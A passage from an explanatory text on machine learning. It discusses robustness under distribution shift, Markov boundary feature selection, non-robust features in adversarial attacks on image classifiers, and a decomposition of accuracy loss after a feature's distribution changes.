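| Boosted trees | 85.2% | 77.0% | 81.2% | 69.9% |
| Neural network | 83.6% | 73.3% | 80.5% | 69.7% |
| IRM | 71.2% | 64.9% | 67.9% | 61.2% |
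| REx | 59.7% | 63.1% | 54.4% | 56.6% |

REx lost no accuracy in the new setting, and IRM lost less than the ordinary methods did, but the ordinary methods were still much more accurate there.

### What it costs to leave a feature out

Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary for Tabular Prediction*, studied a less restrictive selection, the Markov boundary. This is the smallest set of features that makes all the others redundant. It consists of the answer's direct causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects, so when the answer is a disease, it includes the symptoms. On 3,450 artificial tasks, restricting models to the true boundary reduced their typical error by 35% for a simple linear method and by 4% for boosted trees, which already largely ignore useless features. But features selected by estimating the boundary from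 data rarely did better than the full set.

With enough data, including a redundant feature does less harm than omitting a needed one. For a linear model with *n* training examples and noise variance σ², each redundant feature adds roughly σ²/*n* to the expected squared error, as long as the features are few compared with the examples. This added error shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but the error from omitting a needed feature remains however much data there is. Methods for estimating the boundary also tend to omit too many features.

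These tasks had the same distribution in training and testing, so they show why using all features is a good default but not whether it is safe under a shift. A study of hospital patients in *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts and causal steering* suggests that careful feature selection need not reduce predictive performance much. A model with all features accounted for 76.1% of the variation in length of stay, and one with 21 features selected by causal analysis accounted for 74.5%. A model with only the three features selected from the data shared between two groups of patients accounted for 52%.

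The evidence favours using all features unless there is a specific reason to expect a feature's link to the outcome to break. Hospital markings on X-rays are an exception, because nobody expects a metal token to indicate pneumonia at other hospitals, and developers can crop it out. For most features in a table, no one knows in advance which links will weaken by more than half.

### Features that an attacker can alter

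A feature can predict the answer in every hospital and still fail under attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that image classifiers rely on "non-robust features", patterns that help to predict the answer but that an attacker can reverse with tiny changes to the image. The many weak features in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues work the same way.

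They supported this with two experiments. In one, they changed the training images so that only robust features remained useful. Networks trained on these images in the ordinary way resisted attacks fairly well but were less accurate on natural images. In the other, they altered each image slightly so that a network mistook it for another class, and labelled it as that class. A picture that looks like a dog might have the label "cat". New networks trained only on such pictures could still classify ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The training labels look wrong to a person, so the networks must have learned from the slight alterations, and the features they learned must also be present in photographs of real cats.

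This explains why an attack designed for one network often fools another, since both have learned the same fragile patterns. But it does not explain every attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots of one network and involve no pattern in the data. It is also doubtful that people find the fragile patterns incomprehensible, as Ilyas and colleagues suppose. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed the label that a computer would give to an adversarial image. Their accuracy was well above chance for most of the images.

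Non-robust features therefore differ from spurious ones. Small changes can easily alter a faint texture, even if it is linked to cats in every collection of photographs. A metal token that helps a model classify images from one hospital is harder to alter, but useless at the next hospital. This difference is one reason why training against attacks can increase reliance on spurious features, an effect that Moayeri and colleagues found.

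### Which changes lower performance

For a fixed model, simple arithmetic separates the effect of a feature's distribution from everything else. Let *a*ⱼ be the model's original accuracy among cases with value *j* of the feature, and *b*ⱼ its accuracy among such cases now. The change in overall accuracy is

Σ (*P*ⱼ − *q*ⱼ) *a*ⱼ + Σ *P*ⱼ (*b*ⱼ − *a*ⱼ).

The first sum is the effect of some values becoming more common. It is zero if the model is equally accurate for all values, however high the population stability index. In the second row of the table of invented cases, it accounts for the whole 19.6-point loss. The second sum is the effect of changes within each group. These include shifts in other features and a broken link between the feature and the answer, which accounts for the entire 80-point loss in the third row. Selection stability appears in neither sum, because it affects performance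 only when developers choose the features again and retrain the model.

A bank can calculate the first sum as soon as new applications arrive, if it recorded the model's accuracy for each group. This sum would be more informative than the index alone, since it gives the expected loss in points of accuracy. The bank can calculate the second sum only once it knows the true answers.
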